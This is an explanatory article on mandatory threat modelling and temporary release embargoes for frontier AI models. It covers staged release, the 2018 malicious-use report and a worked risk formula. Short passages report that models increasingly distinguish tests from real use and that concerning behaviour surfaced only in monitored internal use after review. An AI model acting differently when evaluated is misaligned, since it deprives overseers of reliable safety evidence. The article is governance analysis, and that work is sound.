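# Threat modelling and temporary embargoes before frontier AI releases, and how countries could coordinate them

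## What would a required threat model and a temporary embargo mean?

A required threat model would mean that developers of the most capable AI systems have to work out how a new system could cause serious harm before giving the public access to it. If the danger looked too great, a temporary embargo would delay the release for a limited time while the developer and others reduced it. Countries would also align their rules so that a delay in one of them is not pointless. The proposal goes back in part to a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others on malicious uses of AI. It became a practical question in 2026, when companies and the US government held back several models.

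### Frontier models and late surprises

A general-purpose AI model can write, translate, program and analyse images, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as AI advances. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) used nearly the same definition. It also defined dangerous capabilities as a system's abilities to cause significant harm through deliberate misuse or accident.

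Models acquire these abilities through training rather than being programmed with them line by line. Developers feed a model an enormous collection of examples and adjust the strengths of its billions or trillions of internal connections, known as weights, until it predicts the examples well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then shapes the model for particular uses. Predicting text only roughly approximates what the developer wants, and a model can pick up abilities that nobody intended. Developers can roughly forecast a model's capabilities from the amount of computing power and data used, but Belfield notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) that perfect prediction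 is impossible and surprises can appear during training.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a clear case. It could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. *After Mythos*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said these skills did not come from specialised training. The model had improved in many areas, including this one. By contrast, the Chinese developer Z.ai deliberately trained its model GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A threat model for GLM-5.3 could therefore have come before the training run.

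Tests on the finished model help, but they miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and that the company paused access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence that a model is safe.

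### The stages of release

Developers can give access to successively larger groups, with checks between the stages. This is staged release.

A model's first users are the developer's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes this internal deployment as a key source of benefits and risks. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a public launch exposes a company to scrutiny, but governments and the public generally cannot see how it uses a model internally.

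Trusted partners are vetted organisations that may use a model before the public can. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software.

The next stage is paid access through the developer's servers, usually using an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The customer receives answers but not a copy of the model, so the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts.

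The last stage, which some developers never reach, is to publish the weights. The model is then open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, run it in private and alter it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a broader group and through an API, and that its weights followed once safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai co-wrote the paper, so this account is partly the company's description of its own conduct.

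A developer can withdraw internal, partner and API access because the model stays on machines it controls. Governments can also force a withdrawal. In June 2026, a US export-control directive effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, and the government later lifted the restrictions, as Sexton (2026) recounts in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Withdrawal does not undo damage that users have already caused. A rival may also have trained its own model on the withdrawn model's answers, a technique known as distillation, which can spread capabilities even when the original weights stay private.

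A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but no one can recall weights once they are published, and Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. A small number of harmful training examples can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The argument for holding a model back is therefore strongest just before its weights are published.

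Even there, delaying a capable open model can hurt defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading US models declined to help, according to Axios.

### Threat model, uplift, safeguards and embargo

Suppose a shop plans to sell a pocket device that opens most front doors in seconds. Before selling it, the owner writes a threat model, which sets out who might misuse the device, what they would have to do (buy it, find an empty house, get in, carry things off unnoticed), how likely that is and how much they would steal. Burglars already have crowbars, so the owner also asks how much more they could steal with the device than without it, which is called the uplift. Selling only to registered locksmiths would be a safeguard. An embargo would keep the device off the shelf for sixty days while lock-makers shipped a stronger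 lock. Publishing a model's weights is like posting the device's design on the internet.

For AI, a threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm with or through a system, by what steps, and how likely and severe that harm would be. It covers the model itself as well as people, because a model may act harmfully without any criminal directing it. Several developers, including Meta and Anthropic, already use threat modelling, but mostly voluntarily.

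Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar term, marginal risk, for the risk that a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Both depend on the baseline. If a capability is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, another model that offers it adds little. But a developer that compares each model only with the one before it may find every release acceptable while the total danger grows, a problem that Tse and colleagues raise.

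Safeguards make a model harder to misuse or less likely to act harmfully. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers filtering training data, later training, monitoring and controlling who gets access. It also covers tests before deployment, which inform the design of the other safeguards. Monitoring and access control depend on the developer's servers, so they stop working once the weights are public. Many companies publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

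An embargo is a temporary hold on releasing a model, with a stated end date or conditions for ending it. It can apply to only some stages of release. For example, it could keep the weights private while allowing API access, or block public access while letting trusted partners continue using the model.

### How an embargo differs from its neighbours

| Measure | What it stops | Who imposes it | How it ends |
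| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embargo | Release of a model beyond a stated group | A body with legal authority | On a stated date, or when stated conditions hold |
| Pause in training | Further training | A developer or a government | When whoever ordered it lifts it |
| Licence requirement | Any release without prior permission | A licensing authority | When the authority grants permission |
| Permanent ban | A model or a capability altogether | A legislature or regulator | Only if the law changes |
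| A company's own decision to wait | Release of that company's model | The company | When the company chooses |

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. An embargo on release would not have reduced those risks, which is a limit of the proposal. Toh (2026) makes the same point for the Brennan Center for Justice in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, arguing that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

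Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview looked much more like an embargo. The company's testers had found that the model could combine software flaws into complete attacks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the primary reasons for avoiding a general release. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until safeguards could control its most dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic set that condition itself and would also judge whether it had been met. ARI calls the decision responsible "yet ultimately voluntary" and sees little that would reliably compel the next developer to show the same restraint. The directive against Fable 5, by contrast, had legal force, but when the government lifted the restrictions, it never explained what had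 changed.

A duty to test differs from an embargo because a model could pass its tests and be released the same day. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It treats a complete ban on the most dangerous capabilities as a separate question.

An embargo is similar to a licence, but a licence makes the developer wait for approval, while an embargo lets it release the model unless somebody orders a hold. Any extension of that hold must be justified. Sexton's proposal combines features of both. Every frontier model would have to pass a review, and a model that failed could not be released to the public, but decisions to block a release would be "time-bound and reversible" as far as possible.

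### The proposal as a sequence of steps

The UK government's 2023 document already listed much of the sequence as voluntary practices. Companies would assess risks, set thresholds in advance, commit to measures at each threshold, check the remaining risk, and prepare to pause if the measures were not ready. The proposal adds a legal duty and a time limit.

1. The developer models the threats. This can start before training, when the company already has an expected capability level, which Belfield suggests sharing with governments. The developer revises the account when tests or internal use turn up something new.
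2. The developer tests the model against those threats, ideally alongside an external auditor, meaning an organisation independent of the developer that checks its safety claims. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers have to assume that somebody will strip out the safeguards, so they should also test deliberately altered copies.
3. Somebody decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree, while conceding that the science of testing probably could not yet support a complete set. A model below the threshold goes out without delay.
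4. If the model is above it, the release waits. The order says which stages of release it covers and when, or on what conditions, it will end. Trusted partners may keep their access.
5. The developer and others use the time to reduce the danger. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, and outsiders can repair whatever the model might attack. OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give those who protect computer systems an advantage that may not last.
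6. At the end of the hold, the deciding body allows the release, extends the hold or refuses. Without a limit on extensions, step 6 could turn a temporary embargo into a permanent ban that nobody ever voted for.

### Three disputes

Step 3 leaves open who decides, which is the first point of dispute. ARI argues that the decision should not rest on a developer's judgement alone. Sexton considers two alternatives for the United States, either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, or government-licensed private auditors. An agency may be slow and is open to political pressure. Auditors paid by the companies they check may approve releases without proper scrutiny.

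The length of a hold is just as contested. People need enough time to make repairs, which argues for a longer hold. The catch-up time, meaning the time until another developer or an open-weight model offers the same dangerous capability, argues for a shorter one. In the spring of 2026, ARI expected several other companies to match Mythos within weeks or months. Once they have, holding back the first model protects very little and still keeps it from customers and defenders who could use it.

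The third dispute is about countries that do not join. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and governments face a similar trade-off if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable measures. The competition is close enough for this to matter. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. It beat two American models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed both on a test of building attacks. A US embargo on either American model would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 on schedule, which was two weeks later than it might otherwise have chosen.

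## What did the 2018 report on malicious use propose?

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed further study of whether AI researchers should assess the dangers of some results before publishing them, and whether they should sometimes delay publication. They raised questions about who should decide, how long a delay should last and what other countries would have to do, but mostly did not answer them.

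### Authors, scope and reasoning

The 100-page report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), a summary on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the work. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop behind it, held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. On the first day, participants from AI, cybersecurity, robotics and other fields worked through possible attacks and defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The authors conceded in the final text that they still disagreed on many points.

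Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report, were at OpenAI when it came out and later moved to Anthropic. Haydn Belfield, another co-author, wrote the 2025 paper on information-sharing mentioned earlier.

The 2018 report covered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It left out accidents and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, both of which the present proposal has to deal with.

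"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes the properties of AI systems and the attacks they make possible. A trained system can do some tasks faster or more cheaply than a person, and copying it multiplies the work it can do. It may outperform any human at a task. It can let an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. Software and research findings spread quickly, and AI systems have weaknesses of their own. The report expected three changes unless defences kept up.

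Existing threats would expand. The main example is spear phishing, sending a fraudulent message written for one particular victim. The attacker has to pick a worthwhile target, research that person's contacts and write something plausible, all of which takes skilled labour. If software does part of the work, more people can run such attacks, run them faster, and target victims who were not worth the effort before. They might not need to speak the victim's language.

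New threats would appear too. Some would involve things people cannot do unaided, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a swarm. Others would target AI systems themselves. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign could make a driverless car misread it.

Finally, the authors expected the typical attack to change. Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attempts and a few good ones, and automation weakens that trade-off. Attacks would therefore become more effective and more finely targeted. They would also be harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

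The report gives an early account of uplift, but it contains only the beginnings of a threat model, because its authors attached no probabilities to their scenarios and said that these were not definitive forecasts.

### Digital, physical and political security

The report applied this reasoning to three domains. In digital security, there were no publicly documented AI-based attacks at the time, according to the report, only experiments by researchers who wanted to improve defences. In one experiment, a fully automated system wrote tailored tweets that got many recipients to click on a link. In another, researchers trained software to alter malicious programs until antivirus tools no longer detected them. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within a year.

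The report's discussion of physical security covered drones, robots and driverless cars. It predicted a growing gap between attack and defence, because radar, nets and guards are expensive while drones and the software to steer them were becoming cheap and common. It identified manufacturing as a point where somebody could intervene, since a single company, DJI, held about 70% of the consumer drone market. It noted a similar point in AI itself, because large trained systems were costly to build and sat in the data centres of big companies, so a criminal could not easily get one elsewhere. An embargo on a frontier model depends on the same difficulty.

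The third domain, political security, covered surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. The authors thought authoritarian governments stood to gain most, because software could sift the data they already collected but could not afford to analyse. "Deepfakes", videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, spread on the website Reddit while the report was being written. The authors judged that a crackdown by Reddit and other sites had not stopped the technique but had probably slowed its spread, at least among less skilled users.

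### The recommendations

Four general recommendations followed:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
2. Researchers should take seriously that their work can serve good and bad ends, let this influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harmful applications.
3. The AI field should import good practice from fields with more experience of such problems, above all computer security.
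4. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

The report's recommendations are mild. The first tells policymakers to avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits are commensurate. The more specific ideas fall under four areas for further research, and the report calls those exploratory as well.

The report proposed work in four areas. One was learning from cybersecurity, including red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and private reporting of flaws in AI systems so that developers could fix them before the flaws became public. A second was building a culture of responsibility through education, ethical standards and protection for whistleblowers. A third was technical and policy measures, such as better privacy protection, spreading AI-based defences widely, and monitoring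 the hardware that AI needs. The fourth was openness, and the idea of an embargo comes from this area.

### Openness and its limits

In 2018 AI researchers published almost everything, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should withhold some findings or delay publishing them for security reasons, and explored four approaches.

The report's first proposal was risk assessment before publication. A researcher would ask what harm a capability could do if it became widely available, and use the answer to decide whether to publish and how much. The report stressed that openness comes in degrees. A vague description of a result helps few people to copy it. Pseudocode, which outlines the steps of a program, helps more, and source code with a trained model and a tutorial lets almost anyone use it. Sharing less raises the skill and computing power an attacker needs,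 but it also slows research and obstructs legitimate uses. The report gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which might be too risky to publish in full even though security researchers could use it to test defences.

The report left open how far such a system should go. If researchers restricted only a handful of papers, as in biotechnology, the drawbacks might be small. If restriction became common, as it is for software flaws, someone would have to balance the interests of everyone affected. Computer security already did this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the software maker negotiate time for a repair. The closest the report came to an embargo was its idea of AI institutions that would hold back publication "until appropriate safety measures, or means of secure deployment, can be developed", while the researchers kept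 the credit for their discovery.

Another approach, central access licensing, is essentially what developers now call API access. The licence is the provider's terms of use, not a government permit. The provider can forbid misuse in the contract and limit how fast anyone uses the system, which makes mass attacks harder. The report lists several weaknesses. Attackers may be able to reconstruct a system by studying its answers to many queries. Honest researchers lose access to the system's inner workings. The arrangement works only while outsiders cannot build an equivalent, so it depends on what is now called catch-up time. It also concentrates power in the provider, and some people at the workshop considered such concentration the biggest threat from AI.

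Under a sharing regime that favours safety, developers would give a hazardous capability only to organisations that met certain criteria, such as having good security and accepting random inspections. These organisations would study the capability together and publish it if they found no harm in doing so. The authors took the idea from existing networks in which companies exchange information about cyberattacks. They also asked whether every AI development should go through a stage of limited sharing. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to trusted partners resembles this arrangement.

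The last approach was to study other dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear technology, chemicals and biological engineering. Governments had tried to control encryption through export rules, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Like AI, encryption is immaterial, runs on ordinary hardware and can both protect and harm people. The report warned that governments might try similar controls on AI, and advised them to avoid such controls or use them very cautiously. It preferred the argument among biologists over gain-of-function research, which makes organisms more dangerous in order to study them, as a model of how to debate disclosure.

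"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" raised specific concerns about restricting publication, beyond a general preference for open science. Companies might cite misuse to protect an advantage over competitors, so the report suggested that anyone who restricts publication should state the reasons publicly. It also raised the question of whether risk assessment would be premature before people knew which research mattered most for security. It considered controls on code unlikely to succeed fully, because some developers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal the code, but more likely to work against less capable attackers. If this is right, an embargo would do more against ordinary criminals than against foreign intelligence services.

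### No legal duty, fixed term or treaty

The report did not propose requiring developers to assess a system before release. It asked whether governments should hold developers liable when others misuse their technology, or exempt them from liability. Later proposals went much further. The UK government set out voluntary thresholds in 2023, and Microsoft and Sexton called for compulsory testing or review in 2026.

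The report also gives no length for a delay and no procedure for extending or ending one. Sexton demands that a decision to block a release be time-bound, but the 2018 report has no such requirement. Its closest historical example is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which it credits with promoting a moratorium on certain experiments while scientists developed ways to contain the organisms.

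The report devotes a single question to coordination between countries, asking whether governments should consider international agreements to encourage cooperation on AI security. It also contains reasons to doubt that states would agree. It calls a strong ban on autonomous weapons unlikely because key states opposed one, and it attributes the failure of UN talks on hacking in 2017 to states' reluctance to set precedents that might later constrain them. But it also raises an idea that a treaty might use, which is to track computing hardware much as inspectors already monitor nuclear material and chemical plants under existing agreements.

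The report also differs from the present proposal in that it mainly concerned research papers, code and the models released with them. A company that now sells access to a frontier model may publish very little about how the model works, and a rule that covered only publication would not apply to the sale.

### The early argument over openness

*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, traces the phrase "malicious use of AI" to a 2016 online answer by the researcher Ian Goodfellow. The 2018 report made the category more concrete. OpenAI's *Preparing for Malicious Uses of AI* described two years of work on the company's internal policies, and soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a charter predicting that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. According to Shevlane, no other prominent laboratory was making that argument in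 public. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms and that acting on them was harder. OpenAI acted in 2019 by releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages, and Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a comparable model.

Many researchers disliked the idea. Some said that AI advances in such small steps that nobody can say which paper makes a line of work dangerous. One mocked OpenAI by joking that a slightly better score on a standard test must mean the model was now dangerous. University researchers, who already felt that companies were taking too much credit, also resented that a laboratory calling its system dangerous was calling it a breakthrough too. Others rejected responsibility for misuse, saying that they made tools and users decided what to do with them.

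The most practical objection was that somebody else would build the same thing. Shevlane largely agrees that an open research field is badly suited to a coordinated delay. One leading conference in 2020 accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because reproducing GPT-2 took roughly $25,000 to $50,000 of computing and a frontier model takes vastly more. Far fewer developers would therefore have to agree to a delay, though it would still fail if one of them published its model's weights.

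Of the newer ways of sharing that Shevlane studied, API access to OpenAI's later model GPT-3 differed most from ordinary scientific publication and gave the laboratory the most responsibility for how people used its work. It put central access licensing into practice. That approach was first proposed for exceptional cases but became a normal way to sell AI.

### How the forecasts have fared

The University of Cambridge announced the report as a forecast of rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. Its authors were more careful, writing that some scenarios might prove impossible within five years and others might never happen. The five years after publication ended in February 2023.

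In one of the report's scenarios, AI improves fuzzing, which finds software flaws by feeding a program many unusual inputs. Large companies and governments benefit first. A year or two later, criminals in eastern Europe use the same methods to build WannaLaugh, a program that locks people's devices and demands €300 to unlock them. It infects hundreds of millions of devices.

The capability arrived by April 2026 at the latest, with Mythos Preview. That was about three years after the window, and it came from a general-purpose model rather than improved fuzzing. Defenders got access first, as in the story, but their head start looks shorter than a year or two, since Z.ai had GLM-5.3, now an open-weight model, by August. So far, no known AI-built attack has come near the scale of WannaLaugh.

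**Imitated voices.** The 2018 report identified no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from a real recording. In 2024, Clark reported in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft had built VALL-E 2, a system that Microsoft said matched human speech after hearing as little as three seconds of a voice. This forecast also came true a little late. Microsoft had no plans to release the system, but Clark expected somebody to use the capability soon anyway, because showing that something is possible can be enough to spread it. A developer that announces a dangerous capability while withholding the model may therefore shorten its own embargo.

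**Mass-produced propaganda.** The technology for this arrived early. Within a year of the report, GPT-2 could write coherent false stories, and by 2024 anyone could train a model of its class for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). The harm was slower to appear. In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI essentially argued that its worries about misuse of GPT-2 had been overblown. That is evidence about one weak model and does not settle how later systems have affected public debate.

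In the report's robot assassin scenario, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb slips in among a German ministry's own machines, recognises the finance minister and explodes. No publicly known attack matches this. The components existed in 2018, so the lack of such attacks is probably due more to attackers' goals and the methods that already work for them than to the state of AI.

These cases suggest that the report was more accurate about what AI would be able to do than about what people would do with it. A regulator who used the report to time an embargo could have acted too early on text and then been unprepared for how quickly hacking skills spread.

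### Criticism and second thoughts

The robot also drew the sharpest early criticism. In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, Malik (2018) argued that the story works only if the ministry fails to check for explosives, in which case a person could carry the bomb in just as well. He added that terrorists had been turning to cruder methods, such as driving cars into crowds. Similarly, he argued that people had lived with doctored photographs for 30 years before fake videos, and that false stories succeeded because a fragmented society was willing to believe them.

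Malik's first objection amounts to a demand to measure uplift. It succeeds against the robot example, because the robot adds little to what a determined killer can already do. It is weaker against automated hacking, where a model can carry out many attacks that few people could carry out themselves. Malik also objected to the remedy. He wrote that restricting research findings to a select few people and institutions might produce a dystopia of its own. Brundage and colleagues had reported the same worry from their workshop but set it outside their scope, so the report doesn't compare the danger of concentrated power with the danger of misuse.

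In the 2024 passage that Willison quotes, Clark compared the GPT-2 decision to trading on a financial market, where you can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when. In an excerpt reproduced in *GPT2 Five Years On*, he wrote that advocates should push a few ideas that would be good in any future, instead of designing policy around one confident account of the risk. He also warned that risk-based proposals tend to give a regulator a great deal of power, and that governments rarely return such power: "Policy is a ratchet". Assessing a model before release fits his advice fairly well, since it is useful whichever danger turns out to be real, but a power to block releases fits it badly unless the law limits how long each hold can last.

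Brundage, who had led policy work at OpenAI before leaving, accused the company of rewriting its safety history in its 2025 account of GPT-2. OpenAI had attributed its earlier caution to a mistaken belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. But a delay can be reasonable under uncertainty even if the feared harm never comes, and the 2018 report's case for assessing risk before publication did not depend on such a leap.

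## How is a threat model of an AI system built?

Brundage and colleagues asked researchers to work out what harm a capability could do before publishing it, but gave them no procedure. Recent laws and voluntary commitments mostly leave the method open too. In practice, analysts use a method that is mostly older than AI. They choose a harm, describe the people who might cause it, break the path to it into steps and look for the step where most attempts fail. They then ask whether the AI model makes that step easier, estimate the uplift, subtract the effect of safeguards and state how unsure they are.

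### What comes from security and safety engineering

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by splitting it into smaller events and giving each one a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the study as the first large application of two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and traces forwards what happens if each safety system works or fails. Engineers call the whole approach probabilistic risk assessment.

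In computer security, an attack tree sets out the routes an intruder could take to reach a goal, and the steps along each route. Another method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, breaks expected losses into how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. The formula used below is similar to this one.

These methods work best when analysts can list in advance the ways a system can fail, as they can for a pump. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which might contribute to a fraud, a break-in or a laboratory project. Some of its abilities appear only after training, and its wrong answers can look right. The harm also depends on people outside the system, so Jackson and colleagues treat a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk in itself. Nobody can tell from a high score on a hacking test who will use the model, against whom, or how well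 the victims defend themselves.

One adaptation they describe starts from the system instead of from known attacks. Assessors go through the model's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what could go wrong if the model were good at something and if it were bad at it. This should catch some dangers that nobody has yet seen, though it probably also turns up more dangers than anyone can analyse in detail.

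### Choosing the harm and the actors

A threat model usually covers one harm at a time, since attacking a company's computers and making a biological weapon have few steps in common. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each defined by an attacker, a target and a method. They favoured attacks that were already common, dropped unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists against critical infrastructure, and kept only cases where they expected AI to help. Favouring common attacks makes data easier to find but biases the models towards past attacks, and they concede that a new kind of attack would need a different approach. They also measured all harm in dollars, which makes the scenarios comparable but obscures any deaths.

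The next step is to describe the actors who might misuse the system. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, August 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares how twelve developers' safety frameworks do this. Some frameworks are specific. Magic's, for example, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others say only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no actor. Two companies can therefore get results that aren't comparable, even when they test for what sounds like the same danger.

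Zhang proposes that developers rate the actor on six attributes before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the design of a trial in advance. Each attribute has four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
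| Organisation | One person or a handful sharing every task | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Less than a day | Six months or more |

The tiers for money are based on what past attackers spent. Of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. There is little evidence for the top tier. Money also affects how to run the tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that models complete more hacking tasks when they can use more computing power, so a test on a small budget underestimates what a rich attacker could do.

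Two of Zhang's example profiles show why separate ratings help. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with months available and less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals who have more money and more skill with AI, but know little about their targets and want to be paid within a week. Both might be rated "moderately capable" overall. But the researcher already has the knowledge and would mainly want help with planning, so testers should recruit participants with expertise and set them planning tasks. For the criminals, a test should measure how far the model fills gaps in their knowledge.

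Assigning the tiers still takes judgement. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for technical skill, which means running a model on one's own equipment, although the profile includes little experience beyond consumer products. The taxonomy also has no row for motive. Motive largely determines how many such people exist and how often they try, which are two of the four numbers a quantitative threat model needs.

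### Finding the step that stops most attempts

An attack usually requires several steps to succeed. Suppose a criminal group has to get into a company's network, gain an administrator's rights, reach the backup copies unnoticed and lock the files. If the chances of success at each step are, for illustration, 50%, 50%, 5% and 80%, one attempt in a hundred succeeds (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.01). Reaching the backups is the bottleneck, because 95% of the attempts that get that far fail there.

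A model that made the last step certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success from 1% to only 1.25%, while one that tripled the chance at the bottleneck, from 5% to 15%, would raise it to 3%. Tripling the chance at any other step would have the same effect, but a step that already works 80% of the time cannot improve that much. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues for splitting attacks into steps in this way. An analyst who finds a step where unaided attackers nearly always fail also knows which ability to test the model for.

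A general-purpose model complicates the search because it may help with everything at once. If it raised the first three chances by half and made the fourth certain, the overall chance would be 4.2%, higher than if it only tripled the bottleneck. Jackson and colleagues expect abilities to move together in practice. For example, a model that is useful for writing malicious code is probably also useful for avoiding detection. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent, partly because checking the links takes so much work. Five inputs have 10 possible pairs, and ten inputs have 45.

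### Measuring the uplift

Developers' main ways to find out whether a model removes a bottleneck include automated tests and red teaming. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they show only that the model has an ability, not what a criminal would achieve with it. The results of red teaming depend on who the experts are and what resources they have.

Uplift trials are more direct. Much like in a drug trial, researchers give the model to one group and compare its results with those of a similar group without it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as those with only ordinary internet search. The effect is large, but it does not mean that four times as many novices could make a weapon, which also takes materials and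 practical skill.

Measuring uplift requires a baseline of what attackers can do without AI, which is getting harder to observe. As attackers build AI into their work in ways that leave no trace in incident records, Jackson and colleagues expect that only controlled trials with recruited participants may be able to provide that baseline. Some actors, such as foreign intelligence services, cannot be recruited for these trials.

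### The formula and a worked example

Multiplying four numbers gives the expected harm:

**yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success**

All the numbers in this example are invented. The chances of success with and without the model come from the four-step attack above.

| Case | Criminal groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Loss per success | Yearly harm |
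| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the model | 200 | 2 | 1% | $10 million | $40 million |
| With the model, no safeguards | 200 | 3 | 3% | $10 million | $180 million |
| With the model and safeguards | 200 | 3 | 1.6% | $10 million | $96 million |

The safeguards remove 70% of the two-percentage-point rise in success, leaving 0.6 of a point. They reduce the uplift from $140 million a year to $56 million. This is a fall of 60% rather than 70% because the groups still make the extra attempts. Those attempts would leave an uplift of $20 million a year even if safeguards removed the whole rise in success.

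The estimated harm also depends on how a safeguard fails. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model. If 30% of the groups got past the safeguards and the other 70% gained nothing, not even extra attempts, the harm would be $82 million instead of $96 million. A threat model should therefore state what each safeguard is meant to stop.

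The 70% has to come from testing. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how companies test safeguards. They test them separately to find weak components, and together because components that work alone can fail in combination. Testers need the threat model because a filter that stops a novice may not stop a professional.

When inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the input with the widest range of believable values matters most. The ranges below are also invented, and each row changes one input in the case without safeguards.

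| Input | Believable range | Yearly harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 150 to 250 | $135 million to $225 million |
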